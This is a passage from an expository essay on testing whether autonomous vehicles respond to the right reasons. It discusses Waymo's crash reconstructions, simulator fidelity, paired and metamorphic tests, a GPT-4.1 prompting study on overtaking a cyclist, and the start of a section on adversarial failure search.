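The verdict on the five runs depends on the pass criterion. Four pass if the car only has to avoid a collision, and three pass if it must stay at least 5 metres from the cyclist. *Efficient Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles via Adaptive Search over Crash-Derived Scenarios* (2025) classes a run as free of risk when a version of the time to collision stays above 2 seconds, and only two runs meet that standard. All five pass if the car only has to avoid crossing the centre line, including the run that ended in a collision, because the car braked in a straight line.

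ISO 34502, the 2022 international standard for scenario-based safety evaluation of automated driving, describes two ways to set a safety objective. Developers can limit how often the system behaves hazardously, for example to once in a given number of hours. Or they can compare the system with a reference model and require it to prevent any accident that a competent and careful human driver could prevent.

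The verdict on the cyclist scenario changes when the software is compared with a reference model, here an attentive driver who takes one second to start braking and then brakes as hard as the software. This driver needs 15.75 metres to stop and would hit the cyclist from 13.5 metres, where the software stops in time. From 9 metres both hit the cyclist, but the software hits at a lower speed. The software never does worse than the driver, so it passes all five runs, including the one in which it collides.

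Waymo combines both approaches. Its reference model represents an unimpaired driver whose eyes are on the conflict. For each scenario, the engineers simulate the model braking, swerving left and swerving right, and credit it with the best of the three outcomes, although a human would have to choose one. The software must cause no more collisions than the model, and no more events with a high predicted risk of serious injury. The threshold for that risk is 5% in collisions between vehicles, 1.5% for child pedestrians and 10% for other pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists.

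Waymo makes this comparison on totals for groups of similar conflicts, such as vehicles cutting across the taxi's path, and on totals for all vehicles and for all pedestrians and cyclists. Kusano and colleagues consider it impractical to beat the model in every variation of every scenario. A group can therefore pass even though the car failed to brake for a particular cyclist, if it did better than the model elsewhere in the group. Passing does not establish that the car responds to cyclists in every scenario of a range.

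Criteria based on collisions also tend to miss braking for no reason. A car that stopped abruptly whenever anything moved near the road would hit very few cyclists. Waymo's collision count leaves out impacts that affect only the rear of the taxi and impacts while it is stationary, although its count of serious injuries includes them. Unnecessary braking violates the tracking condition just as a failure to brake does, and safety engineers also treat it as dangerous. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) describes an example from ISO 21448, a standard on hazards that arise without any malfunction. The hazardous behaviour in the example is unintended emergency braking, which must be no more likely than rear-end collisions caused by human drivers.

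### Staging a situation that did not happen

Suppose a car records a drive on which a cyclist waits behind a parked van and the car passes at 50 km/h. The recording doesn't show whether the car would have braked if the cyclist had pulled out. Testers can change only the cyclist's path in the recording and run the same version of the software again.

This closely matches the form of the tracking condition, since the simulator introduces the reason while the mechanism stays fixed. Editing a recorded drive also keeps the imagined situation close to the actual one, which matters on Lewis's account of such conditionals. Waymo uses recordings on a larger scale in what it calls simulated deployments. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) describes how engineers run one version of the software against historical driving logs and estimate the collisions that would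 have occurred.

The other road users are harder to simulate. If the car brakes hard in the edited scene, the driver behind it should react, but the recording shows only what that driver did when the car didn't brake. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) acknowledges that such simulations predict what could have occurred and can't definitively predict what would have. It suggests assigning probabilities to a range of human reactions.

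This uncertainty affects some conclusions more than others. The driver behind may affect whether a crash follows, but mostly doesn't affect whether the car begins to brake for the cyclist, because the car has to act before anyone can react to it. A simulated run is therefore better evidence of how the car first responds than of how the encounter ends.

### Waymo's replay of fatal crashes

Fatal crashes are too rare for testers to wait for them. Waymo's cars drove 6.1 million miles on public roads in 2019 without a severe collision, and estimates suggest that showing an effect on fatal crashes would take more than 10 billion miles. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2021), in *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes*, reconstructed crashes involving human drivers and simulated Waymo's software in place of those drivers.

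The researchers started with all 107 fatal crashes recorded from 2008 to 2017 in Chandler, Arizona, part of the area where Waymo's taxis operate. An outside engineering firm reconstructed the vehicles' movements from police reports, photographs and other records, without knowing what the reconstructions were for. The researchers removed crashes with missing records, unsuitable vehicles or roads that the taxis would not use, which left 72. They then replaced one driver at a time with the software, which gave 91 cases. In 52 the software replaced the *initiator*, the driver who made the first unexpected move, and in the other 39 it replaced the *responder*, who had to react.

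Simply putting the software into the old scene would not have been a fair test. If the original driver was speeding, software that keeps to the limit might arrive at the junction later and miss the other car by luck. The researchers therefore lined up each case as follows:

1. They worked out where the two vehicles would have met if neither had tried to avoid the other.
2. They ran the software along the same road without the other vehicle, and adjusted its timing so that it would arrive at that point at the same moment as the other vehicle.
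3. They started the scored run far enough back that the other vehicle was out of sensor range, and let the software react as it normally would. The other vehicle held its course and never braked.

They ran each case five times and reported the worst result. No case ended in a crash in some repeats and not in others.

| Role of the software | Cases | Collision avoided | Collision less severe | Collision unchanged |
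|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initiator | 52 | 52 | 0 | 0 |
| Responder | 39 | 32 | 4 | 3 |

The software never needed to brake or steer hard as initiator, and as responder it avoided 20 of its 32 collisions without any urgent manoeuvre. In the three unchanged cases, another vehicle hit its vehicle from behind, once while it was waiting at a red light.

The software reduced severity by widely varying amounts in the four less severe collisions. In one, it cut the speed at impact from 39 to 13 mph and the predicted risk of serious injury from 11% to 0.7%. In another, the speed fell only from 43 to 35 mph and the risk from 48% to 37%. Waymo told the public in *Replaying real life* (2021) that the software had avoided or mitigated every crash except those in which another vehicle struck the Waymo vehicle from behind. That is true, but it groups the four collisions that still happened with those the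 software prevented.

Some drivers in fatal crashes may have been distracted or impaired, so doing better than them is a modest achievement. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2026), in *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, therefore compared the software with Waymo's model of an attentive human. In 16 simulated conflicts from the Chandler reconstructions, the software prevented 12 collisions and the model prevented 10. They estimated that the software removed 93% of the risk of serious injury and the model removed 84%. A difference of two collisions in 16 is too small to establish much on its own.

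The 2021 study had other limits, most of them acknowledged in the paper. The researchers simulated only one version of each crash, although police records leave the exact speeds and positions uncertain. They mostly didn't know what other traffic was nearby, so a lorry that blocked the view may be missing from the simulation. Their simulated sensors performed as real ones do on average, without the occasional lapses. Some of the avoided collisions were close calls that a small change could have turned into crashes. Crashes caused by humans also can't reveal mistakes that only a machine would make. The researchers all worked for Waymo.

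### Safe for the wrong reason

Suppose a car approaches a pedestrian crossing in 200 simulated runs, with a pedestrian on it every time. Testers vary her speed, her clothing and the light. The car stops in every run without touching her, so it passes any criterion based on collisions or distance. It might have stopped because it detected her, or because it is programmed to stop at every crossing on its map, even empty ones.

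Both programs behave identically in all 200 runs, and more runs with a pedestrian would not distinguish them. A single run with an empty crossing might, because the second program would stop even with no one there. In terms of the tracking condition, the second program responds to the crossing and not to the person. This matters for safety because it would not stop for someone who steps into the road between crossings. Tests that change one reason at a time are based on comparing runs with and without that reason.

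Waymo's crash study contains such a comparison, although it does not present it as one. To set the timing, the researchers ran the software without the other vehicle, and it arrived at the point of impact just when the other vehicle would have. With the other vehicle present, the software avoided the collision in 32 of the 39 responder cases. The researchers changed nothing else between the two runs, so the software must have reacted to the other vehicle in those 32 cases, which a record of safe outcomes alone could not have shown.

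The initiator cases are harder to interpret. In 13 of the 52, the human driver had run a red light, and obeying the light was enough to avoid the crash. For the timing run, the researchers gave the software an artificial green light, because otherwise it would have stopped. The scored run therefore added both a red light and another road user. The software most likely stopped for the light. That is a good reason to stop, but the result does not show whether it would have stopped for the other road user on a green light.

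The responder cases help to fill this gap. The software avoided a collision in all six cases where the vehicles crossed at right angles. In five of them the other driver had run a red light, so the software could not have relied on a red light of its own to stop. Each type of case therefore supports a claim about a different reason, and a single score for avoided crashes would hide that difference.

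### The gap between simulator and road

In the simulator, the car passes the test with the cyclist who pulls out 13.5 metres ahead, stopping 2.3 metres short. Suppose that on the road the software needs 0.7 seconds to react instead of 0.5, and the brakes slow the car at 5 metres per second squared instead of 6. The car then needs 14.4 metres to stop and hits the cyclist. The same two errors make no difference to whether the car hits the cyclist 27 metres ahead. A simulator has to be more accurate for scenarios closer to the boundary between passing and failing, and testers often choose such scenarios.

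Whether a simulator is good enough also depends on what testers want to know. The practitioners whom Song and colleagues interviewed said that a simulator good enough for testing planning may be unsuitable for testing perception. Simulators poorly reproduce how real materials, reflections, shadows and sensors behave. Some interviewees expected improvements from 3D Gaussian splatting, which builds realistic simulated scenes from recorded images, but they said that materials and reflections remain difficult. A poorly simulated pedestrian could lead to wrong claims about reasons in either direction, because the software might detect her in simulation but miss her on the road, or the reverse.

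One interviewee, a senior engineer at a British technology company, said that engineers often have to compress a model to fit the car's computer, and that the compressed version may behave differently from the one they developed. If testers simulate the original, they have not held the mechanism fixed, even though both versions come from the same training. Companies therefore repeat the simulation with the compressed version.

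The most direct check on a simulation is to run the same scenarios on a real test track. In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) used simulation to select test cases, then ran them with a real autonomous vehicle at an industrial test facility. They concluded that simulation can be effective at finding cases worth running on the track, and that testers can systematically measure the gap between simulated and track results. Simulation used this way does not have to be right about every case, since the verdict comes from the track test.

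Before each launch of a driverless service, Waymo repeats about 70 of its scenarios on a test track with the same software, using soft mannequins so that collisions harm no one. Engineers check that the simulator produced at least as many collisions as the track, and that in most runs the simulated car was level with or ahead of the real one at the same moment. A simulated car that is further ahead has generally braked later or less, which makes the simulator's estimate of collisions conservative, as Kusano and colleagues report. However, the comparison includes only pedestrians, cyclists and other soft targets. Engineers can't use it to check the simulated high-speed conflicts between vehicles, which are among those that Waymo considers too dangerous to stage.

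Zhao and colleagues propose comparing failure rates instead of individual runs. They start from pfs, the chance that the system fails in a scenario drawn at random from the operational distribution, and estimate it once from road data and once from the simulator. Their measure is called *risk estimation fidelity*. A simulator has $(\epsilon, \alpha)$-fidelity if

$$\Pr\left(\,|\hat{\theta}^s - \hat{\theta}^r| < \epsilon\,\right) > 1 - \alpha,$$

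where $\hat{\theta}^s$ is the estimate from simulation and $\hat{\theta}^r$ the estimate from the road. The assessor chooses $\epsilon$, the largest acceptable difference, and $\alpha$, the acceptable chance of exceeding it.

In an invented example from Zhao and colleagues, a failure is a near-miss. A car has 17 near-misses in 500 scenarios on the road, a rate of 3.4%, and 45 in 2,000 comparable scenarios in simulation, a rate of 2.25%. The assessor wants 95% confidence that the two rates differ by less than 2 percentage points. The observed difference of 1.15 points is below that limit, but both rates come from limited samples. The standard error, a measure of how much an estimate would vary from sample to sample, is 0.81 points for the road rate, 0.33 for the simulator rate and 0.88 for the difference between them. Treating the difference as normally distributed, Zhao and colleagues calculate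 a probability of about 0.83 that it is below 2 points. The simulator fails the test because this is less than the required 0.95.

Part of the difference comes from chance and part from bias in the simulator. Running more simulations reduces the part due to chance. With 4,000 runs and 102 near-misses, the probability in the example rises to 0.91, which is still too low. Only a better simulator reduces the bias. After an improvement, the simulator produces 58 near-misses in 2,000 runs, a rate of 2.9%, and the probability rises to just over 0.95. The assessor can now run 50,000 scenarios in simulation. With 1,415 near-misses, the estimated rate is 2.83%, with a 95% interval from about 2.69% to 2.98%.

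That narrow interval applies to the simulator. The only road evidence is still the 17 near-misses, which by the same method are compatible with a true rate between about 1.8% and 5.0%. A tolerance of 2 percentage points is also large when the rate itself is about 3%, and it would be useless for rare events. If a car crashed in one scenario in 100,000, a simulator in which it never crashed would differ from the road by only 0.001 percentage points and would pass. Zhao and colleagues point out that relative error often matters more than absolute error, that their normal approximation breaks down when failures are rare, and that a small road sample will then usually contain no failures at all. They add that trust in a simulator must also rest on the quality of its physical models and its development.

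A simulator can also match the road's rate of near-misses without reproducing the same failures, as Zhao and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose the near-misses on the road all involved cyclists at dusk, while those in the simulator all involved lorries in daylight. The rates could be identical, but the simulator would misrepresent whether the car responds to cyclists at dusk. To support a claim that the car responds to a particular reason, testers need the simulator and road results to agree in scenarios where that reason is present and in the same scenarios without it.

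Zhao and colleagues also suggest treating the two kinds of error differently, because a hazard that the simulator misses is far worse than a simulated failure that never happens on the road. This makes sense for safety, and Waymo's track comparison follows the same principle. But a simulator that overpredicts collisions is less useful for showing that a car fails to respond to a reason, since a car that doesn't brake for the simulated cyclist might have braked for a real one. Engineers would have to reproduce the failure on a track before they could count it as evidence against the car.

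## Tests that change one reason at a time

Driving a car through a crossing twice, once with a pedestrian and once without, tests the tracking condition directly, because each run checks one of its two conditionals. The comparison is valid only if the road, the light, the car's speed and the software stay the same.

Changing one reason is harder than changing one object in a simulator. Suppose the reason is an oncoming van that makes it dangerous for a self-driving car to overtake a cyclist. Deleting the van also deletes its headlights and shadow, and the car might be reacting to those. Testers can add a third run in which the van stands in a lay-by across the road, where it is easy to see but gives no reason to stay behind the cyclist. If the car stays behind in that run too, it is reacting to vans in general rather than to the danger.

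Physical quantities also tend to change together. If the car and the van both travel at 14 metres per second, they approach each other at 28, so the van is 48 metres away at a time to collision of 1.7 seconds and 238 metres away at 8.5 seconds. A car that overtakes at 8.5 seconds but not at 1.7 may have judged the gap correctly, or it may have failed to detect a van 238 metres away. Testers can separate these explanations by starting the van at 100 metres each time and changing only its speed. The van then looks the same size at the start of every run, but it would meet the car after 5 seconds if it travels at 6 metres per second and after 2.9 seconds if it travels at 20.

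### A known relation in place of a known answer

Software engineers use a similar method when nobody knows the correct output of a program. Suppose a program calculates sines, and the tester has no independent way to check its output for 1.3 but knows that $\sin(\pi - x) = \sin x$. The program should then give the same result for 1.3 and for $\pi - 1.3$. If the two results differ by more than rounding error, the program has a fault. Engineers call this method *metamorphic testing* and the rule that links the two outputs a *metamorphic relation*.

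The method suits driving because people who disagree about the right manoeuvre may still agree about how it should change. The specialists in the cyclist case disagreed about crossing the double line. They would presumably all accept that a van two seconds away counts more strongly against overtaking than a van eight seconds away, and that the van's colour doesn't matter. If $p$ is the share of runs in which the car overtakes, these two judgements become

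$$p(\text{van at 2 s}) \le p(\text{van at 8 s}) \qquad\text{and}\qquad |\,p(\text{white van}) - p(\text{blue van})\,| \le \epsilon,$$

where $\epsilon$ allows for random variation between runs.

If a pair violates one of these relations, the car's behaviour is wrong in at least one of the two scenarios, and testers still have to work out which. A pair can also satisfy a relation when the car is wrong in both scenarios. For example, a car that always overtakes satisfies both relations above. Testers therefore also need pairs in which the behaviour has to change, such as a clear road paired with a van one second away.

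### Thirteen reasons in a prompt

Suryana and colleagues built *CARE-Drive* to make comparisons of this kind with vision-language models, which take images and text and produce text. They gave three versions of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 a driver's view of the road from the CARLA simulator and a written description of the scene, and asked each to choose between following the cyclist and overtaking. They left out newer models such as GPT-5.2 because of cost and limited access. Because a model can answer the same question differently each time, they asked each question 30 times.

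In the first comparison, the road had a double solid line, the opposite lane was empty, and the car had been behind the cyclist for 24 seconds. One prompt described only the model's task. Another added thirteen kinds of reason taken from the interviews with specialists, including safety, rule compliance, efficiency, comfort and fairness. It put avoiding physical harm first and gave principles for weighing the rest. Some prompts also included instructions to reason step by step or to work through each option's benefits and risks as separate branches. The table shows how many of the 30 answers were to overtake.

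| Prompt | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1 mini | GPT-4.1 nano |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Task and reasons | 20 | 15 | 0 |
| Task, reasons, step-by-step reasoning | 30 | 28 | 8 |
| Task, reasons, separate branches | 30 | 25 | 11 |

The researchers report that the models also never overtook when the prompt asked for step-by-step or branching reasoning but gave no reasons. The reasoning instructions alone therefore can't explain the change from 0 to 30.

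But this test changed thirteen reasons at once, so it can't show which of them mattered. Adding the reasons one at a time would have taken thirteen prompts, or 390 answers per model. Testing every combination would have taken 8,192 prompts. The experiment also had no control prompt that added irrelevant text of similar length. The instruction to weigh legality against other reasons may have acted as permission to cross the line, whatever the other reasons were.

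If the prompt is part of the software, changing it creates a different mechanism, so the test compares two mechanisms in one situation. Fischer and Ravizza's test instead holds the mechanism fixed and changes the situation. The two-prompt result still has some bearing on the tracking condition, because designers can use a prompt to give a system their reasons.

### One prompt in 120 conditions

The second stage comes closer to Fischer and Ravizza's test. The researchers kept GPT-4.1 and the branching prompt with all thirteen reasons, but changed the description of the road, which now always included an oncoming vehicle. They combined five times to collision, from 1.7 to 8.5 seconds, with three following times of 12, 18 and 24 seconds. They also varied whether another vehicle was behind the car, whether the passenger was in a hurry, and whether the model's explanation was limited to a few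 sentences or could be any length. This gave $5 \times 3 \times 2 \times 2 \times 2 = 120$ conditions, for which they collected 3,600 answers in total.

A design that runs every combination is called a full factorial. Unlike changing one factor from a single starting point, it can reveal that a factor matters in some circumstances and not in others. To summarise the answers, the researchers fitted a logistic regression, which predicts the probability $p$ of overtaking from the formula

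$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = -1.953 + 3.015\,T + 1.330\,B - 0.872\,U - 0.049\,F - 4.184\,L.$$

The left side is the logarithm of the odds. A probability of 75%, for example, gives odds of 3 to 1. $T$ is the time to collision and $F$ the following time, both rescaled so that the shortest value is 0 and the longest is 1. $B$ is 1 when there is a vehicle behind, $U$ is 1 when there is a passenger in a hurry, and $L$ is 1 when there is a limit on the explanation. Each is otherwise 0. With every variable at 0, the predicted probability is 12.4%. The table shows what happens when one of them changes to 1.

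| Change | Coefficient | Odds multiplied by | Predicted probability of overtaking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to collision 8.5 s instead of 1.7 s | +3.015 | 20.4 | 74.3% |
| Vehicle behind | +1.330 | 3.8 | 34.9% |
| Passenger in a hurry | −0.872 | 0.42 | 5.6% |
| Following time 24 s instead of 12 s | −0.049 (not significant) | 0.95 | 11.9% |
| Explanation of a few sentences | −4.184 | 0.015 | 0.2% |

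Suryana and colleagues conclude that the model's decisions respond to reasons, though unevenly. They interpret the effect of time to collision as a response to safety, and the effect of the vehicle behind as a response to social pressure. The passenger's hurry and the long wait should have favoured overtaking, but the hurry had the opposite effect and the wait had almost none.

### How much of the conclusion holds

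The largest effect in the table comes from the length of the explanation, which is no reason for or against overtaking a cyclist. In the fitted formula, a vehicle behind has the same effect as adding about three seconds to the time to collision. An instruction to be brief has the same effect as removing more than nine seconds, which exceeds the 6.8-second range the researchers tested. When the model had to be brief, it almost never overtook, however far away the oncoming vehicle was.

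One could reply that limiting the explanation also limits the model's reasoning, and so changes the mechanism much as a strong drug changes a person's. GPT-4.1 with long answers might then be responsive to the gap while GPT-4.1 with short answers is not. That reading is reasonable, but the responsive version would be hard to use, because long answers took about 17 to 20 seconds in the researchers' earlier trials, longer than any time to collision in the experiment. Short answers took about 4 to 6 seconds, and the researchers used them when they connected the model to a simulated car. The car overtook when the lane was empty and stayed behind when a vehicle was coming, so it responded to the presence of traffic, but this replay did not vary the size of the gap.

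The effect of the vehicle behind is also less clear than its coefficient suggests. Before the factorial stage, the researchers tried the branching prompt in three scenes, all with a following time of 24 seconds. The table shows how many of 30 answers were to overtake.

| Scene | Long answers | Short answers |
|---|---|---|
| Empty lane, nobody behind | 23 | 29 |
| Oncoming vehicle 8.5 s away, nobody behind | 28 | 0 |
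| Empty lane, vehicle behind | 12 | 1 |

The first and third scenes used the same picture and differed only in what the text said about a vehicle behind, so comparing them isolates the effect of mentioning that vehicle. The vehicle behind made overtaking much rarer in this pair but more common in the factorial stage, where another vehicle was coming the other way. A driver might reasonably show the reverse pattern, because a vehicle close behind may take up the space an overtaking car would need to drop back into, and this matters most when something is coming. The regression has no interaction terms, so it could not show such a reversal even if the data contained one. The researchers do report that the effect of time to collision depended on how long the car had been behind the cyclist. After 18 or 24 seconds, the overtaking rate levelled off and sometimes fell at the longer times to collision.

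The researchers chose the branching prompt because it agreed with the specialists more often than step-by-step reasoning did. In the scene with an oncoming vehicle, they counted 28 decisions to overtake out of 30 as strong agreement, although the specialists had judged a case with an empty lane. They then ran the factorial stage in the same scene. Differences between the 120 conditions can still be informative, but the overall rate of overtaking comes from a configuration picked partly because it tended to overtake. It would be fairer to choose the prompt on one set of scenes and test it on another.

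The paper's methods section describes the first comparison, which produced the result of 30 out of 30, as allowing explanations of any length, but its results section describes them as limited to a few sentences. Later trials in the same scene produced 29 out of 30 with short answers and 23 out of 30 with long ones, so the first comparison probably used short answers. If so, the evidence that stated reasons lead to overtaking and the evidence that the model responds to the gap come from different settings.

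The images were the same in all 120 conditions, so GPT-4.1 learned about the gap, the vehicle behind and the passenger's hurry from the text. The experiment tested how the model used a stated time to collision, but not whether it could judge one correctly from a camera. The narrow confidence intervals come from 3,600 answers to variants of one prompt about one road. More answers would narrow them further but would not show how the model would respond to different wording or to a merging lorry.

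In the abstract, the researchers describe testing whether reasons "causally influence" decisions, but in the discussion they disclaim causal conclusions. They changed the text while keeping the scene fixed, so the change in text did cause the change in answers. The model may have used the reasons as reasons, or it may have responded to some other feature of the text, such as its permissive tone.

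Three findings hold despite these objections. Adding the block of reasons changed GPT-4.1's recommendation in the empty-lane scene. With long answers and an oncoming vehicle, the model overtook more often when the gap was larger, and almost never when it was 1.7 seconds. The passenger's hurry did not make the model more likely to overtake, although the model was prompted to consider efficiency. All 360 explanations that the researchers checked from the three-scene trials acknowledged that crossing the line was illegal. But a model can mention a reason that doesn't change its decision, as the finding about hurry suggests, so testers need to compare pairs of trials.

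### Where the expert verdict came from

*CARE-Drive* measures agreement against a single correct answer, to overtake, which Suryana and colleagues attribute to a clear majority of the specialists. The 2025 version of their interview study supports that claim less firmly. The main question asked what the specialists believed everyone on the road would do next, and the researchers worded it to avoid prompting opinions about what the car *should* do. Some specialists gave such opinions anyway, and the study cites six of the 18 by number for the view that the car should overtake.

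Several specialists who predicted overtaking expected the human driver to take control and do it. The specialists later ranked three manoeuvres by preference. Those rankings would have been a better reference, but the study did not analyse them. The specialists' case also included a passenger who had to reach an important meeting, which is not among the conditions that *CARE-Drive* lists for its first comparison.

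If drivers take over, the system that has to track reasons includes them. George, Suryana and colleagues (2026) tested this larger system in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*. They put 24 people in a driving simulator with a partly automated car that silently steered towards a motorcyclist, so the drivers had to intervene to prevent a crash. The more their steering conflicted with the car's, the less they felt it understood their intentions. Testing a language model alone can't reveal conflicts of this kind.

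### Scoring a path against several people's reasons

A different approach needs no expert verdict. Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Alignment of Automated Vehicle Decisions with Human Reasons*, score each path a car could take by how well it fits the reasons of the people it affects. The score of a path $T$ is

$$S(T) = B(w)\sum_i w_i \sum_b \alpha_{ib}\,F_{ib}(T).$$

$F_{ib}(T)$ measures how well the path satisfies reason $b$ of person $i$, on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged over the path's duration. The weights $\alpha_{ib}$ set the relative importance of one person's reasons, and the weights $w_i$ set the relative importance of the people. The factor $B(w)$ lowers the score when the weights $w_i$ are unequal and is 0 if any person's weight is 0.

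In the researchers' example, a car comes up behind a cyclist riding at 5 km/h on a road with a 30 km/h limit. A policymaker wants the car to stay in its lane, the driver wants to avoid delay, and the cyclist wants space and doesn't want a car following for long. The policymaker's score is 1 while the car stays on its side and $e^{-0.2d}$ when it is $d$ metres over the line. The driver's score is 1 until the wait exceeds a set limit and $e^{-0.2t}$ when the wait is $t$ seconds over that limit. The cyclist's score is the product of two similar terms, one for how close the car is and one for how long it follows.

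The researchers compared four paths, three that overtook the cyclist with a small, medium or large gap and one that stayed behind. With equal weights for the three people, overtaking with the smallest gap scored highest and staying behind scored lowest. Other paths scored highest under other weights, and small changes in the weights could abruptly alter which one did. The researchers therefore say the weights need to be chosen carefully, and they don't claim that equal weights are right.

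The constants in the formulas matter as well as the weights. Both formulas use 0.2, so at any moment being one metre over the line lowers the score as much as being one second over the driver's limit, to 0.82 in each case. A car 3.5 metres over, entirely in the wrong lane, scores 0.50 with the policymaker, while a driver ten seconds past the limit scores 0.14. Anyone who thinks a double line matters more than ten seconds of delay would choose different constants, and a different path might then win. The balance factor can't change which path wins, because it depends only on the weights and multiplies every path's score by the same number. Its reported values also need checking. For weights of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, the paper gives a factor of 0.487, but its printed formula gives about 0.40.

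*CARE-Drive* describes scoring methods of this kind as relying on intermediate results that only a modular system provides. Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues say their method also suits end-to-end planners. Both claims are partly right. Testers can score any path a car outputs, but with a separate planner they can also see the paths it rejected and check whether any scored higher than the one it chose.

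A high score doesn't show that the car took the path because of anyone's reasons, since a car that always overtakes with a small gap would get the top score in this example. Testers could combine the two methods by scoring the chosen path with and without a particular reason, for instance by replacing the cyclist with a slow tractor whose driver doesn't mind being followed. If the car's choice stays the same when the highest-scoring path changes, the car isn't tracking the reasons as the scores represent them.

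### When the reasons do not settle the choice

Both methods need some standard for what the car should do, and sometimes the reasons may not supply one. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, argues that this is common. Reasons *underdetermine* a choice when they show neither that one option is better nor that the options are equally good. Kozlovski takes an example from the philosopher Joseph Raz, in which someone must choose between a career in law and one as a clarinettist. Neither may be better, yet it seems wrong to call them exactly equal in value.

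A common argument supports that last step. A small raise for lawyers would hardly settle the choice between the two careers, though it would make law the better choice if the careers were exactly equal. The cyclist case may be similar. Suppose overtaking saves 17 seconds and breaks the law, and neither overtaking nor following is better. Saving 18 seconds would probably not settle the choice either.

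Underdetermined cases limit what a paired test can show. Under the tracking condition, the car should act differently when a decisive reason disappears. But in an underdetermined case, a reason can become stronger or weaker while both acts remain reasonable, so testers can't fail a car for changing its behaviour or for keeping it the same. Agreement with experts is also a weaker measure in these cases. If following and overtaking are both acceptable, a model that overtakes 30 times out of 30 has not done better than one that overtakes 20 times.

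Kozlovski argues that none of three proposals solves the problem of deciding which reasons a system should track. The first is to track only good reasons, rather than whatever motivates the user, but good reasons often fail to settle a choice. The second, the moral ODD, excludes some reasons but can leave several that conflict. The third is Mecacci and Santoni de Sio's scale, which orders reasons by how closely they bear on an action. They suggest that a car should act on the most immediate reason that doesn't conflict with a more distant one. In their example, the car lets Lucy drive manually because she wants to, but takes back control when she fails to slow down for an obstruction.

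Kozlovski objects that such a scale requires a common unit, and that there may be none for comparing, say, justice and expedience. The same objection applies to the scored paths, where 0.2 is the conversion rate between metres and seconds. A designer could answer that a car has to act and that its software needs numbers to decide. Suryana (2026), in *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles*, likewise holds that designing cars to respond to human reasons requires quantification. But the numbers would then reflect a policy that someone chose, and the designers could not claim to have measured which act was best.

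Philosophers have suggested ways to choose when reasons underdetermine the choice. One is to adopt a single precise version of a vague standard. Another, from Ruth Chang, is for a person to commit to one option and thereby create a reason for it. Kozlovski leaves open whether either would work for machines, and also discusses a proposal that AI systems should make no recommendation in these cases. A car behind a cyclist can't do that, because if it makes no decision it keeps following the cyclist.

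A road authority could set a precise standard, such as requiring cars to stay behind a cyclist for at least 30 seconds before crossing a double line. Testers could then test the car at 29 and 31 seconds. A pass would show that the car follows the authority's rule, although other rules might have been just as reasonable.

Without such a rule, testers can still check for acts that every reasonable weighing excludes, such as pulling out when a van is 1.7 seconds away. They can also check whether changing a reason shifts the decision in the right direction, but only if they agree on whether that reason favors or opposes the act in that scene. The specialists disagreed about this for safety. Even GPT-4.1's being less likely to overtake when the passenger was in a hurry counts as a failure only to someone who thinks hurry should never make a driver more careful.

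## Adversarial search for failures, and what a failure shows

People decide which reason to change in a paired test, but in falsification, also called adversarial testing, a program chooses scenarios to make the car fail. The program controls the other road users, the weather or the light. It runs a scenario, uses the result to pick a harder one, and stops when the car violates a stated requirement or the budget runs out. This can find failures that nobody thought to test for, but some of them are poor evidence about reasons-responsiveness because no driver could have avoided them.

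### Turning a requirement into a number

A verdict of pass or fail gives the program no hint about where to look next. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, describe the usual remedy, which is to measure how close each run came to a violation. If the car must stay at least 2 metres from a cyclist, the measure is

$$\rho = \min_t d(t) - 2,$$

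where $d(t)$ is the distance in metres at time $t$. A run whose closest approach was 5 metres scores 3, and one whose closest approach was 1.5 metres scores −0.5, which is a violation. This number is the *robustness* of the run, and the program looks for the scenario that makes it lowest.

Engineers often write requirements in *signal temporal logic*, a notation for statements about quantities that change over time. Its main operators are "always" (□) and "eventually" (◇). The robustness of an "always" statement is the lowest value that the statement inside it reaches during the run, and the robustness of an "eventually" statement is the highest. The robustness of two statements joined by "or" is the higher of their two values.

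The notation can also express requirements about reasons. Suppose the car must not be in the opposite lane while an oncoming van is less than 6 seconds away:

$$\Box\,(T \ge 6 \;\text{ or }\; y \ge 0).$$

Here $T$ is the van's time to collision in seconds, and $y$ is the car's distance from the centre line in metres, negative once it has crossed. At each moment the score is the larger of $T - 6$ and $y$. A car 2 metres over the line scores 2 when the van is 8 seconds away and −1 when it is 5 seconds away. The score mixes seconds with metres, and Corso and colleagues warn that quantities with larger values can dominate the score and mislead the search.

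A requirement can be that something bad never happens or that something good eventually happens. A finite run can violate the first kind but not the second, because a car that has followed a cyclist for ten minutes beside an empty lane might still overtake in the eleventh. To catch a car that is too cautious, testers have to add a deadline, such as overtaking within 30 seconds of the lane becoming free.

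### One search in numbers

Take again the car that travels at 14 metres per second when a cyclist pulls out to pass a parked van. Its software starts braking after half a second and slows at 6 metres per second squared. The search can vary the gap $g$ from 9 to 45 metres and the cyclist's speed from 2 to 8 metres per second. With a closing speed of $v$, the robustness is

$$\rho = g - \left(0.5\,v + \frac{v^2}{12}\right) - 2.$$

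The calculation continues past the point of contact, so a negative score gives the extra metres the car would have needed.

Suppose the software also has a fault that nobody knows about. When the cyclist rides at 6.2 to 6.6 metres per second, the software at first classifies him as a moped, predicts that he will wait behind the van, and starts braking after 1.5 seconds instead of 0.5.

A simple search changes one value at a time and keeps any change that lowers the score.

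| Run | Gap | Cyclist's speed | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 m | 5 m/s | 13.8 |
| 2 | 18 m | 5 m/s | 4.8 |
| 3 | 18 m | 4 m/s | 2.7 |
| 4 | 9 m | 4 m/s | −6.3 |

The search finds a violation in four runs, but the violation is worthless. The car is closing at 10 metres per second from 9 metres away. Even if it had braked the instant the cyclist moved, it would have ended up 0.7 metres behind him.

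The testers therefore allow only scenarios in which an attentive driver, who takes one second to react and brakes equally hard, would stay 2 metres clear. For each cyclist speed, the search uses the smallest gap that meets this condition.

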